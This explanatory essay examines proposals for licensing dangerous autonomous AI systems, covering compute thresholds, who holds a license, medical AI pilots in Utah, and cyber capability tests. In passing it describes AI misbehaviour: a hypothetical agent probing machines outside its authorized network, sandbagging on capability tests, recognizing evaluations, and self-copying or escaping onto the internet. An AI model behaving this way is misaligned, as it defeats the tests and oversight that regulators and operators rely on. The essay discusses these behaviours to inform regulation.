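# Licensing dangerously powerful autonomous AI systems

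## What a license for an AI system would be

Licensing of artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposed form of regulation under which a company would legally need a public authority's permission to release a powerful AI system, and perhaps even to build one. Airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks already work under rules of this kind. Since 2023, two US senators, many researchers and companies including OpenAI and Microsoft have at some point proposed something similar for the most capable AI systems, because abilities such as breaking into computer networks could cause very large-scale harm.

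A license is permission that an authority grants only to applicants who meet set conditions, and without which an activity is unlawful. (A software license is different. It sets out what others may do with their copies of a program.) Licensing differs from other regulation in two ways. The activity is unlawful by default, so a developer may not release a system without first getting permission. The applicant also carries the burden of proof, meaning that it must supply the evidence. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) proposed a scheme with both features in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*. Before selling a high-risk system, a developer would have to show that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate to its use and open to correction. Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) had earlier called the default a "presumption of unlawfulness" in *From Transparency to Justification*.

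The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is mixed. If tests plainly show that a system is safe or that it is dangerous, a competent regulator should reach the same result whoever has to prove the case. If the tests are inconclusive, a developer who needs a license must wait, while a developer who is free to release the system unless the regulator finds grounds to forbid it can go ahead. Mixed evidence was to be expected when the current proposals took shape. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that the field lacked a robust and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause mass harm if used.

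### Frontier models and autonomous systems

An AI model is the trained program at the core of a product such as a chatbot. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Anderljung and colleagues used the term more narrowly, for general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon or evading human control through deception. Their definition covers possible dangers because developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and a rule that applied only after someone had demonstrated the danger would often apply too late. US Executive Order 14409 uses the term "covered frontier model" for models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold.

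An autonomous AI system is one that chooses its own intermediate goals and acts on them without step-by-step instruction. A person asks for a result, and the system works out which files to open, which programs to run and which other computers to contact. It need not have a will or consciousness, though popular debate sometimes calls such machines "self-willed". In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, the lawyer Curtis Karnow (1996) described programs that would collect information unasked and carry out decisions without further authorization. His simplest example was a program that infers a coming trip from its user's phone calls and calendar, then books the flight.

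With a passive product, a regulator can ask what happens when people use it as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways. Unlike a power drill, which may be defective but does not choose where to drill, an autonomous system chooses its own means, and some of them may be ones nobody had thought about. Karnow imagined a travel program that reserves five floors of a hotel at Christmas to be on the safe side. The program has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, because it has carried out its assignment with powers that the hotel gave it.

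Licensing an AI system raises the question people normally ask about a new employee or a trustee, which is whether it can be trusted with the powers it will hold. An applicant can show that the system is limited, so that even a bad choice does little damage, or that it is responsible and keeps to its scope even where it is able to go further. Its scope is the set of actions, tools and targets that its operator has authorized for a task. Limits are probably easier to inspect, but they also make the system less useful. As Karnow pointed out, people delegate to such programs because they cannot manage the complexity themselves, and tight restrictions remove the flexibility that made delegation worthwhile.

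### One release under different rules

A hypothetical developer has built a system that can work for days on a customer's computer network, finding and repairing security flaws. An intruder could use the same skill to break in. In the company's own tests, the system twice probed machines outside its assigned network. The engineers have a plausible explanation but no proof. The company wants to start selling access on March 1.

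| Rule | What the developer must do first | What happens on March 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Enter its name and the model in an official record | The release goes ahead once the entry is complete |
| Notification | Tell the authority about the release, perhaps with test results | The release goes ahead unless the authority has the power, and finds grounds, to stop it |
| Voluntary certification | Nothing, unless it wants a certificate that the system meets a standard | The release goes ahead; cautious customers may refuse an uncertified system |
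| Audit | Open its records and systems to an outside examiner | The release goes ahead; the examiner may report the two probes before or after it |
| Supervision with fines | Follow mandatory safety standards | The release goes ahead; the authority must detect a breach before it can punish one |
| Liability | Nothing | The release goes ahead; anyone harmed must sue and prove the case |
| License | Satisfy the authority that the system is safe enough | The release waits for the authority's approval |

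Of these rules, only the license makes the developer responsible for the unexplained probes on the day of release. In practice, lawmakers combine the rules. An audit report can be part of a license application, and a certificate that the law requires before sale is close to a license. Malgieri and Pasquale likewise meant their license to work alongside lawsuits and audits.

Malgieri and Pasquale argue for acting beforehand partly because fines are a weak deterrent. A large company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, and the authorities that impose fines usually have far fewer resources than the companies they watch. Malgieri and Pasquale also argue that some injuries are too serious for compensation to repair, and that once people rely on a product, a regulator can harm them either by acting or by holding back. In early 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned Replika,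 a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT, after many people had come to rely on them, and users suffered distress. Malgieri and Pasquale still thought the bans were justified.

Delay can also do harm. If the imagined security system is safe, each month spent waiting for a license leaves customers with flaws it would have repaired. Anderljung and colleagues warned that premature rules could lock in poor standards and even burden research on making AI reliable. A regulator without enough expertise may also come to depend on the companies it oversees. These drawbacks matter less as the possible harm grows, which is a reason to license only a few systems and apply lighter rules to the rest.

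### How the idea developed

Courts award damages for an injury when someone can trace it to a responsible person. Karnow argued that this tracing would fail once many programs, written by different people and running in different places, produced a result together. He therefore proposed a "Turing Registry" to certify and insure programs. Developers would submit their programs to examiners, who would ask, among other things, how likely a program is to deal with others outside its field, how it responds to remote instructions, and which decisions it can make on its own. A licensing authority today could usefully ask the same questions. More intelligent and adaptable programs would have higher premiums. Once the developer had paid, the Registry would place an encrypted certificate in the program. If a certified program later played a part in an accident, the Registry would pay regardless of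 who was at fault.

No law would have required the certificate. Karnow expected airlines, hotels and other sites to turn away uncertified programs, so developers would apply for commercial reasons. That makes the Registry a voluntary certification scheme combined with insurance, and it protects outsiders poorly. Karnow conceded that it might not cover a neighborhood that lost its electricity because of a program's actions. He left open whether examiners could predict dangerous behavior at all. He also saw that a program that rewrites itself may soon differ from the one the Registry examined. His remedy was to require a certificate on every message the program sends, whatever form the program had taken by then. A licensing authority faces much the same difficulty when a developer updates a licensed model.

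On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. This wording allowed for registration alone, which would not have stopped any release. He was more specific at the hearing, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023). He wanted a new agency that could grant and revoke licenses, specific tests that a model must pass before release (including one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet), and audits by independent experts. He meant the scheme for future systems and thought the models of 2023 did not need it.

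Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, asked for more at the same hearing. He wanted an outside review before any product reached about a hundred million people, and he wanted applicants to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. His example was Auto-GPT, open-source software that gave a language model access to source code and the internet. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses, such as elections, rather than the underlying technology. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted both approaches. The same tool can write a joke or help commit election fraud, which makes it hard to write rules by use, and she could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover such a versatile technology. Hendrix records no detailed design in reply. Microsoft made a somewhat more detailed proposal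 that month. It endorsed licenses with advance notice of large training runs and several checkpoints before release, according to Center for AI Policy's *Support for Licensing* (2023), an advocacy group's collection of statements.

In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues described licensing as one option alongside voluntary certification and supervision with fines. They reserved it for the riskiest activities, where evidence points to a sufficient chance of large-scale harm and other rules appear inadequate. They distinguished a deployment license, which would allow a company to release a model widely, from a development license, which would allow it to build one. The case for a development license is that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that a company may use a powerful model internally without ever selling it. Experimental aircraft offer a precedent, since US law requires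 a special certificate even to test them. Either license could apply to the activity or to the company.

The paper did not call for immediate licensing. In a summary also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager listed as an open question whether licensing was warranted or feasible at the time. They acknowledged that some co-authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and they called suspicion of industry bias healthy. The suspicion has some basis, because rich companies can most easily afford an expensive application. The paper says that regulation can entrench established firms, and it suggests subsidies for smaller ones.

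In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published an outline for a law, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. It proposed a licensing regime, run by an independent oversight body, for companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models and for models in high-risk uses. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), summarized the central duty as registering with that body, so the ambiguity between licensing and registration remained. The outline also included measures from other rows of the table. According to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*, the body could audit companies, and private citizens could sue over harms. Blumenthal hoped for a detailed proposal by the end of the year, Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*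 (2023) reported. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and proposals, lists the outline as proposed and not enacted in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*.

Altman later changed his position, telling another Senate hearing in May 2025 that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* shows him using that word about a milder idea, a requirement that developers vet their systems before release, which need not involve anyone's permission. By September 2026 he was calling the government's voluntary review of Astra, then OpenAI's forthcoming model, a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). A voluntary review is not a license, because it does not make an unapproved release illegal.

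Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its own "critical" level of cyber capability. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues advised against licensing the models of that time, partly because those models did not yet appear to have capabilities that severe. That reason is now much weaker. Their other condition for licensing, that lighter rules appear inadequate, is still in dispute.

### What a licensing scheme has to do

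Anyone who drafts such a license has to provide for the following steps, roughly in this order.

1. The law states which systems need a license and who must hold it. The holder might be the company that trained the model or the company that puts it to work.
2. The applicant shows how the system is limited: what it cannot do, and what it cannot reach.
3. For the powers that remain, the applicant shows that the system uses them responsibly. A safety case can carry both arguments.
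4. The authority decides whether the evidence is good enough. Test results are harder to read if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize that it is being tested, because good behavior in the test may not continue outside it.
5. The authority refuses the license or grants it, possibly with conditions. One possible condition is staged release, in which a few users get access first and others follow as evidence of safety accumulates.
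6. After release, the authority watches for new evidence and withdraws the license if the case for it fails. This works only while someone controls the copies. If the developer has published open weights, the model's parameters for anyone to download, nobody can recall them, and the decision to grant the license is the last one that counts.

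## Deciding which systems need a license and who holds it

A licensing law needs a trigger, which is the rule that determines whether a company must apply, and a holder, which is the person or organization that must meet the conditions and can lose the license. Most proposals for frontier models base the trigger on the amount of computation used in training, because a developer can estimate it before training begins.

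### The compute calculation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. The usual estimate is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A parameter is one of the model's adjustable numbers, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Producing the model's prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

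Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is well above 10^25 and well below 10^26, and lawmakers have seen proposals for thresholds at both. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a plan from ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, would require a license for any training run above 10^25 operations. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 and would have required safety plans rather than licenses.

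The unit matters as well. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, a GPT-4-era proposal for US law, sets its threshold at 10^27 "bit operations" without defining them. One common convention multiplies the number of operations by the bit length of the numbers involved. If the example model uses 16-bit numbers, it comes to about 5.8 × 10^26 bit operations and needs no license. A developer who read the threshold as ordinary operations would think the model was much further below it than it is.

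### Why compute lines age

Neither number marks a point at which models become dangerous. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) found nothing in the research literature to suggest that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of the California bill accepted this and meant the threshold as a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4. Laws often use such proxies, but this one works only as long as models trained with more compute are also more dangerous.

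Computation keeps getting cheaper, so ordinary companies eventually cross a computation threshold that only the largest laboratories could once reach. California's legislators tried to correct for this with a second condition, that the computation cost at least $100 million.

Developers also learn to build more capable models with less computation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. The training used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below California's threshold. Models of this kind also do better when they have more time to think, but the formula leaves out the computation they use while thinking, known as inference compute.

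Training a model with 30 billion parameters on the same 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. That total stays the same whether a customer asks the model one question or runs five hundred copies together for a month. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn against assuming that such a group is less dangerous than one large model just because each member took less compute to train.

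Even counting the training operations has become difficult. When lawmakers first considered compute thresholds, about 99 percent of the computation went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a large part of the internet. By 2025 industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent of the total. Lawmakers now have to decide whether to count the computation that produces artificial training data, or a run that fails and restarts. A model that keeps learning after release would add to its total every day. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a model above the threshold that discovers how to build models with less computation, which the developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. It is unclear whether the law should cover the successor. States may answer such questions differently, and companies have an incentive to arrange their training to stay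 just under the threshold.

These are good reasons not to treat compute as a measure of danger, but weaker reasons to stop using it altogether. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has yet found a model property that works better. A developer knows the amount of compute in advance, and an authority can check it roughly by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Compute is probably best used to decide whose models the authority should examine.

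### Spending, capability and autonomy

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company instead of the model. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The list of such companies changes slowly, and legislators without technical training can understand a budget more easily than a training method. A revenue threshold would be similar, but it would miss a new laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sold nothing. Both thresholds would miss a small company that builds a dangerous system for little money.

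A threshold based on measured capability comes closest to what the public cares about. However, developers can test for an ability only after some training, and experts disagree about which results should cause alarm. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a threshold would reward companies for not testing, because finding a dangerous ability brings new duties. This objection is much weaker if the law requires every developer above some compute or spending threshold to test.

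Autonomy is hard to use as the only test for which systems need a license, because it depends on how someone sets up a model as well as on the model itself. Auto-GPT, which Gary Marcus raised before the Senate, turned an existing language model into an agent, and a customer can do the same after a model's release. Autonomy still matters to a licensing authority because it affects how many mistakes a person will have the chance to catch. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade* describes an article in which Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter consider licensing particularly important for autonomous AI systems in clinics.

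The four triggers give different results for four imaginary systems:

| System | Training compute above 10^25? | Developer spends over $1 billion a year? | Dangerous capability? | Acts autonomously? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large company's writing assistant with 400 billion parameters | Yes | Yes | Unknown until tested | No |
| A start-up's agent that finds security flaws, using a 30-billion-parameter model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
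| A start-up's travel-booking agent, using another small model | No | No | No | Yes |
| A small laboratory's biology model that can help design a pathogen | No | No | Yes | No |

The security agent and the biology model are the dangerous systems, but the two thresholds that are easiest to measure would miss both. An autonomy threshold would catch the travel agent and miss the biology model. A sensible law would therefore combine criteria. It could use compute or spending to determine who has to run tests, then use the test results and the planned degree of autonomy to determine who needs a license.

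Small developers would still escape the licensing requirement. ControlAI would address this by prohibiting certain abilities, such as unauthorized replication, in models of any size. The authority would then have grounds to act once it finds a violation, but it would not check these models before release.

### Harmless work and open weights

Any threshold for requiring a license will cover some harmless systems. The large writing assistant might turn out to have no dangerous abilities, but its developer would still have paid for the tests and waited for the results. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a broad requirement would occupy the government's few technical experts with systems that do not need them. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, supports licensing but shares the concern that it could entrench large companies.

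A high threshold affects only firms that can afford to comply, provided somebody raises it as computation gets cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten developers of frontier systems in the United States. But a high threshold doesn't spare smaller firms if the scheme also covers them. ControlAI's plan includes an application license for anyone who builds a product on a licensed model, so even the maker of a recipe app would have to declare its purpose and sector. The plan would automatically approve new submissions that were substantially similar to existing licenses and brought no significant gain in capability. This would save time, but an official or an agreed test would still have to determine what counts as "substantially similar".

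Open weights are a harder case because anyone who downloads a model can permanently change it, while a company that keeps a model on its own servers can repair a fault or cut off a user. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements* therefore sets lower requirements for hosted access than for publishing weights. It suggests reviewing models above a simple size limit, such as 100 billion parameters, which would include the 400-billion-parameter model and exclude the 30-billion-parameter one. Only the first publication would need a license, since nobody can stop the copying afterward.

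Supporters of open weights can object that the applicant would have to prove a model safe against every change a stranger might make. For a very capable model that may be impossible, so the license requirement would amount to a ban. Independent researchers and small companies, who often cannot train such models themselves, would lose the most. The best reply is that most open models would stay below the licensing threshold, and that publishing a dangerous model above it cannot be undone. This justifies a stricter test for publication, but not automatic refusal. An authority could also consider whether models with the same abilities are already available to download, since refusing another one would then prevent little harm.

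### Chips, training runs and companies

An authority can license several stages of an AI system's development. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a license for the data centers, and OpenAI would need a development license and then a deployment license for the model it trained there. ControlAI similarly divides its licenses into training, compute and application licenses. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements* has licenses for hardware, creation and "proliferation", its word for giving others access to a model.

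Licensing would start with chips because each later stage is easier to hide. Anyone can upload a model anonymously in the time it takes to copy a file, but a large training run needs thousands of specialized chips, usually close together. The holder of a chip license would have to protect the site from intruders and report large training runs. ControlAI would also require cloud companies to check their customers' identities. Chip licenses cannot replace the other licenses, because the same hardware can train both harmless and dangerous models.

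The proposed chip thresholds differ about tenfold. ControlAI's compute license would begin at 10^17 operations per second, equivalent to about 100 of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023 that performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. The hardware-creation-proliferation scheme would begin at about 1,000 chips. Running at full speed, 100 H100s would need a little over three years to reach the 10^25 operations at which a training license becomes necessary, and 1,000 would need about four months. ControlAI's threshold would thus cover many data centers that could not realistically train a covered model alone, although a low threshold does make it harder to split a training run among several sites.

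Ball and Ramakrishnan would direct most regulation at the company, as US law often does with banks and insurers. They think frontier AI is more like a bank's product than a drug. A bank's product can become dangerous overnight if the bank's controls fail, while a drug that has left the factory does not usually become riskier because of something its maker does later. Some of the risks they list do not depend on a particular model's properties. A developer may guard a valuable algorithm badly and lose it to a foreign government, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It may also use a powerful model internally, for example to trade on financial markets, without ever releasing it.

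Their paper leaves open whether these companies should need licenses or only follow lighter rules. Licensing the company would let the authority examine its security, staff and internal use of AI together, but it would not establish whether a particular release is safe. The developer in the earlier example might have excellent procedures and still have a system that twice probed machines outside its network. At least for the most capable systems, a deployment license is therefore needed in addition to a company license.

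### Engineers, users and operators

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes licensing the engineers who build commercial AI products. They would complete standardized training, show that they are competent and follow standards written by their own profession. Those who fell below the standards could lose their livelihood. Her main example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of tools for diagnosis and prediction within months, some in under four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in how the developers had trained or tested the tools, and concluded that none was ready for use on patients, though hospitals were already using them.

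Sharma argues that profit-seeking companies now control design decisions that engineers should make. An engineer who could lose a license would have a strong reason to refuse an order to cut corners. Licensing engineers would probably help prevent mistakes that any competent engineer would avoid, but it would help less with a frontier model whose new abilities surprise everyone who worked on it. Large teams build such models, so deciding whose license to revoke would also be difficult. Licensed engineers could make an application more trustworthy, but the authority would still have to examine the system.

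The "AI driver's licence" would put the duty on users instead. In one version, anyone who wanted to use an advanced system would take a course of about five to twelve hours and pass an exam, and companies would have to check that their customers had done so. The course might prevent careless use, but it would do little about deliberate misuse, one of the main dangers the idea is supposed to address, because this version leaves out background checks to keep the license quick and cheap. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that users usually can't find a fault that arose in training. Some faults, such as a tendency to deceive, may be directed at the users themselves.

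According to *Consciousness Not Needed* (2019), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that AI systems might need licensed operators trained to be hard-nosed and unsympathetic toward them, since people are easily convinced that a machine has a mind. The blogger thought that anyone even half-serious could tell the difference, but the distress of Replika's users in 2023 suggests that people can still become attached to a program. Dennett's suggestion makes little sense for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, and most sense for a system with dangerous powers and few operators, where a person who trusts it too readily could do great damage.

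### Machines that practice medicine

Licensing the machine itself has attracted serious interest in medicine, where the law already limits many tasks to licensed people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than a thousand AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, *JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2025) argues that this approach does not suit general language models and proposes licensing them somewhat like clinicians.

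Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* summarizes how licensing a medical AI would work. The AI would first take a national examination in each competence claimed for it, then complete a supervised "residency" at an accredited health system. Its license would list the functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital could set tighter limits. The AI would retake updated tests every year, and a digital licensing board could put it on probation, require changes or revoke the license.

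Under the proposal, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for higher-risk functions, and the developer would be liable for lower-risk functions with more autonomy. An editorial in the same journal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, called the proposal a "clever thought experiment" and listed defining the responsible parties among its difficulties. Human doctors fear losing their license because they would lose their income and career. A machine probably cannot bear responsibility in this way, so the threat has to fall on somebody else.

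A bill in Congress would go further in its wording. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would count an AI system as a "practitioner licensed by law" to prescribe a drug if a state statute authorized the system to prescribe that drug and the FDA approved, cleared or authorized the system, according to the text in AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025). A member of the House introduced the bill on January 7, 2025, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), lists it as still in committee. The FDA condition would be an obstacle. In July 2026 the agency said it had not authorized any AI chatbots, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported.

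Utah has moved faster by waiving the usual license requirement instead of licensing the machine. A state program can agree to suspend laws for companies that want to test AI services. Under one such agreement, Doctronic began offering AI prescription renewals for about 190 drugs in December 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The system checks the patient's identity and prescription history, asks medical questions and sends difficult cases to a doctor. It may not issue new prescriptions or handle controlled substances. Doctors were to review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine before the AI handled renewals in that class on its own. Doctronic also bought malpractice insurance for the system.

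The early results are encouraging but do not yet justify removing the doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, though an outside team that attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that over the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. However, the sample was small, the physicians worked for Doctronic, and every request still needed a practitioner's authorization.

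Utah's medical licensing board had no say in the decision. Its head told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues learned of the program from the news. In March 2026, eleven board members asked the state to stop it. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that Utah had kept the program and dropped two drugs from the list.

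In October 2026 Nolla Health began offering Utah patients initial prescriptions written by AI for eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' afterward, then checks at least 10 percent each month. Nolla met with the licensing board before it was approved, and the board chose the physician who oversees these reviews. Each prescription carries a clinician's name, although the AI writes it. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two other pilots that began at the same time, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy. For each of the three pilots, the state signed an agreement with a company promising not to enforce certain laws against it.

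Bills elsewhere would create a formal license and give it to a company. Many of them follow a model from the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the software company Palantir. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) describes sophisticated AI as a "Provider" rather than a "Device", and requires malpractice insurance and a bond from which patients could recover money. Iowa's version defines the licensed provider as "a corporate or legal entity", according to BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026), which lists the bill as in committee. A lobbyist for independent physicians told Iowa Public Radio (2026) that a person with medical training should remain as a safety check.

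Giving the license to the company seems right, because a company can pay damages and switch the system off. The clinical comparison is still useful for setting the terms of the license. Utah's phased reviews resemble a residency, and show that an authority can widen a system's autonomy step by step without changing the software.

### When two systems count as the same licensee

Medical licensing relies on the unstated assumption that each doctor is one person who works in one place at a time and is recognizably the same person a year later. Software can run as many copies at once and change with each update, so the law has to specify what the license covers, even if a company holds it.

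Identical copies of a model are the easiest case because one examination can cover them all. If a developer runs ten thousand copies, this is much cheaper than examining ten thousand doctors. But the copies also share any error. A doctor's mistake about a drug interaction endangers some patients at one clinic, while the same mistake in a licensed AI could endanger patients throughout the country on the same day. The authority might therefore limit how many people a newly licensed system can serve, and a suspension should apply to every copy.

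Two copies of a model with identical parameters can need different licenses. A copy that only answers questions about drugs does not have the same powers as one that can send prescriptions to a pharmacy, so the license has to cover the tools and permissions as well as the model.

Updates are harder, because a developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. The yearly tests in the clinical proposal could miss a harmful update for months. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements* suggests that a modified AI might count as a new one if its capabilities, or the total computation used, exceed some threshold. A computation threshold is easier to enforce than a capability threshold, but it works badly for fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model on a billion additional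 tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/15,000 of the original training, yet that may be enough to teach it something dangerous. A threshold low enough to cover such fine-tuning would also cover many harmless adjustments.

A workable license would probably identify the system by its exact parameters, the tools it can use, the instructions and safeguards around it, and the company that controls it. The parameters are easy to check, because a standard calculation can reduce the file to a short code that changes if any parameter does. The code cannot show whether the change matters, so the developer would have to repeat the relevant tests and report the results. Those results should determine whether the authority must approve the system again.

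Several companies may contribute to one system. Penn LDI notes that a medical product may use one company's model, fine-tuned by a second, with additions from a third. It would be reasonable to require the license from the company that puts the final system into use, and to let it rely on evidence from the others for the parts it did not change. This arrangement does not work for open weights, because a person working alone can fine-tune a published model and release the result anonymously. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements* accepts that no authority could enforce a license on such a person, so it places most of the review before training and before the first release.

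## Showing that an AI system is limited

An applicant who says a system is safe because it is limited could mean any of four things: the system lacks the dangerous capability, it cannot reach anything it could harm, it stays within its scope even though it could leave it, or someone can stop it in time. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, if a system had no outside connection for a year, the absence of incidents in that year reveals little about what it can do.

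| Claim | What supports it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The system lacks the dangerous capability | Skilled testers tried hard to bring the ability out and failed | A later attempt succeeds with more computation, better tools, further training or human help |
| It cannot reach the targets | The network blocks every route except a short list, and hired attackers found no other | A wrongly configured router, or an approved website that leads somewhere else |
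| It stays within its scope | It had a way out and a reason to use it, and did not | Unexplained departures, or signs that it recognized the test |
| Someone can stop it | In surprise drills, staff noticed a violation and cut the system off before it could do damage | Harm that happens faster than the response, or that continues after the shutdown |

Strictly speaking, staying in scope is a matter of responsibility, since it depends on what the system chooses to do. But applicants who have no technical barrier to cite are likely to offer it as a limit.

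### Why failing a test is weak evidence

In a capability test, testers give a model a task and record whether it succeeds. One success proves that the model has the ability. A failure may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that the testers gave it too little time, poor tools or confusing instructions. The model may also have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

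The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. In November 2024 it published a template for "inability" arguments, the part of a safety case which shows that a system cannot carry out cyberattacks. Testers cannot let a model attack a real power station, so these arguments usually rely on a simpler task that a real attacker would also have to do. If the model fails at the simpler task even with generous help, it should fail at the real one. The argument fails if the model can find a route that avoids the simpler task, or if the help was not generous enough. AISI has since found that raising the cap on an agent's computation during a test changes its measured capability. A customer who pays for more computation than the testers used may therefore get an ability that the applicant for the licence said the system lacked.

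A system can also score poorly on tests and still have the ability that worries the authority. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test of OpenAI's model, Astra failed to solve most medium and hard hacking challenges and all of the "elite" ones. An applicant could cite those scores as evidence of weakness, but in the same evaluation Astra found and exploited several zero-days, flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about, some of them in widely used software. OpenAI had placed Astra at its critical level, so it could not claim that the model lacked the ability, and its safeguards had to cover both criminal use and unauthorized action by the model itself.

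Claims that a model is unable to do something also weaken as models improve. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login, and has to gain administrator control of the research department's Windows computers. AISI did not plant a route to the goal, as it had in its earlier simulations.

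Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reported that GPT-6 Astra solved the simulation in all 11 runs that it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The median cost of a success was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. An authority that had accepted Sol's failures as proof that OpenAI's models could not solve the simulation would have been wrong as soon as Astra arrived.

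The result does not mean that Astra can break into any company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explained that there was no security team defending the network and that AISI had turned off an important Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation. A router error also let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to protect. But AISI said that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. An applicant who claims inability needs to show the most a model can do, and a capability test shows only the least it can do under the test's conditions.

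An inability claim should therefore probably have an expiry date. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025. For models with open weights, the claim also has to hold after fine-tuning. In October 2026 AISI reported that developers' filtering of training data for open protein models was an effective safeguard, but that fine-tuning could perhaps undo it.

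### Keeping the system away from its targets

A model with a dangerous capability can still be safe if it has no way to reach a victim. Developers usually run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. If the sandbox has an open internet connection, the agent can do harm without breaking out, as AISI learned from its own tests in July 2026, so it is not enough to test whether the agent can break out.

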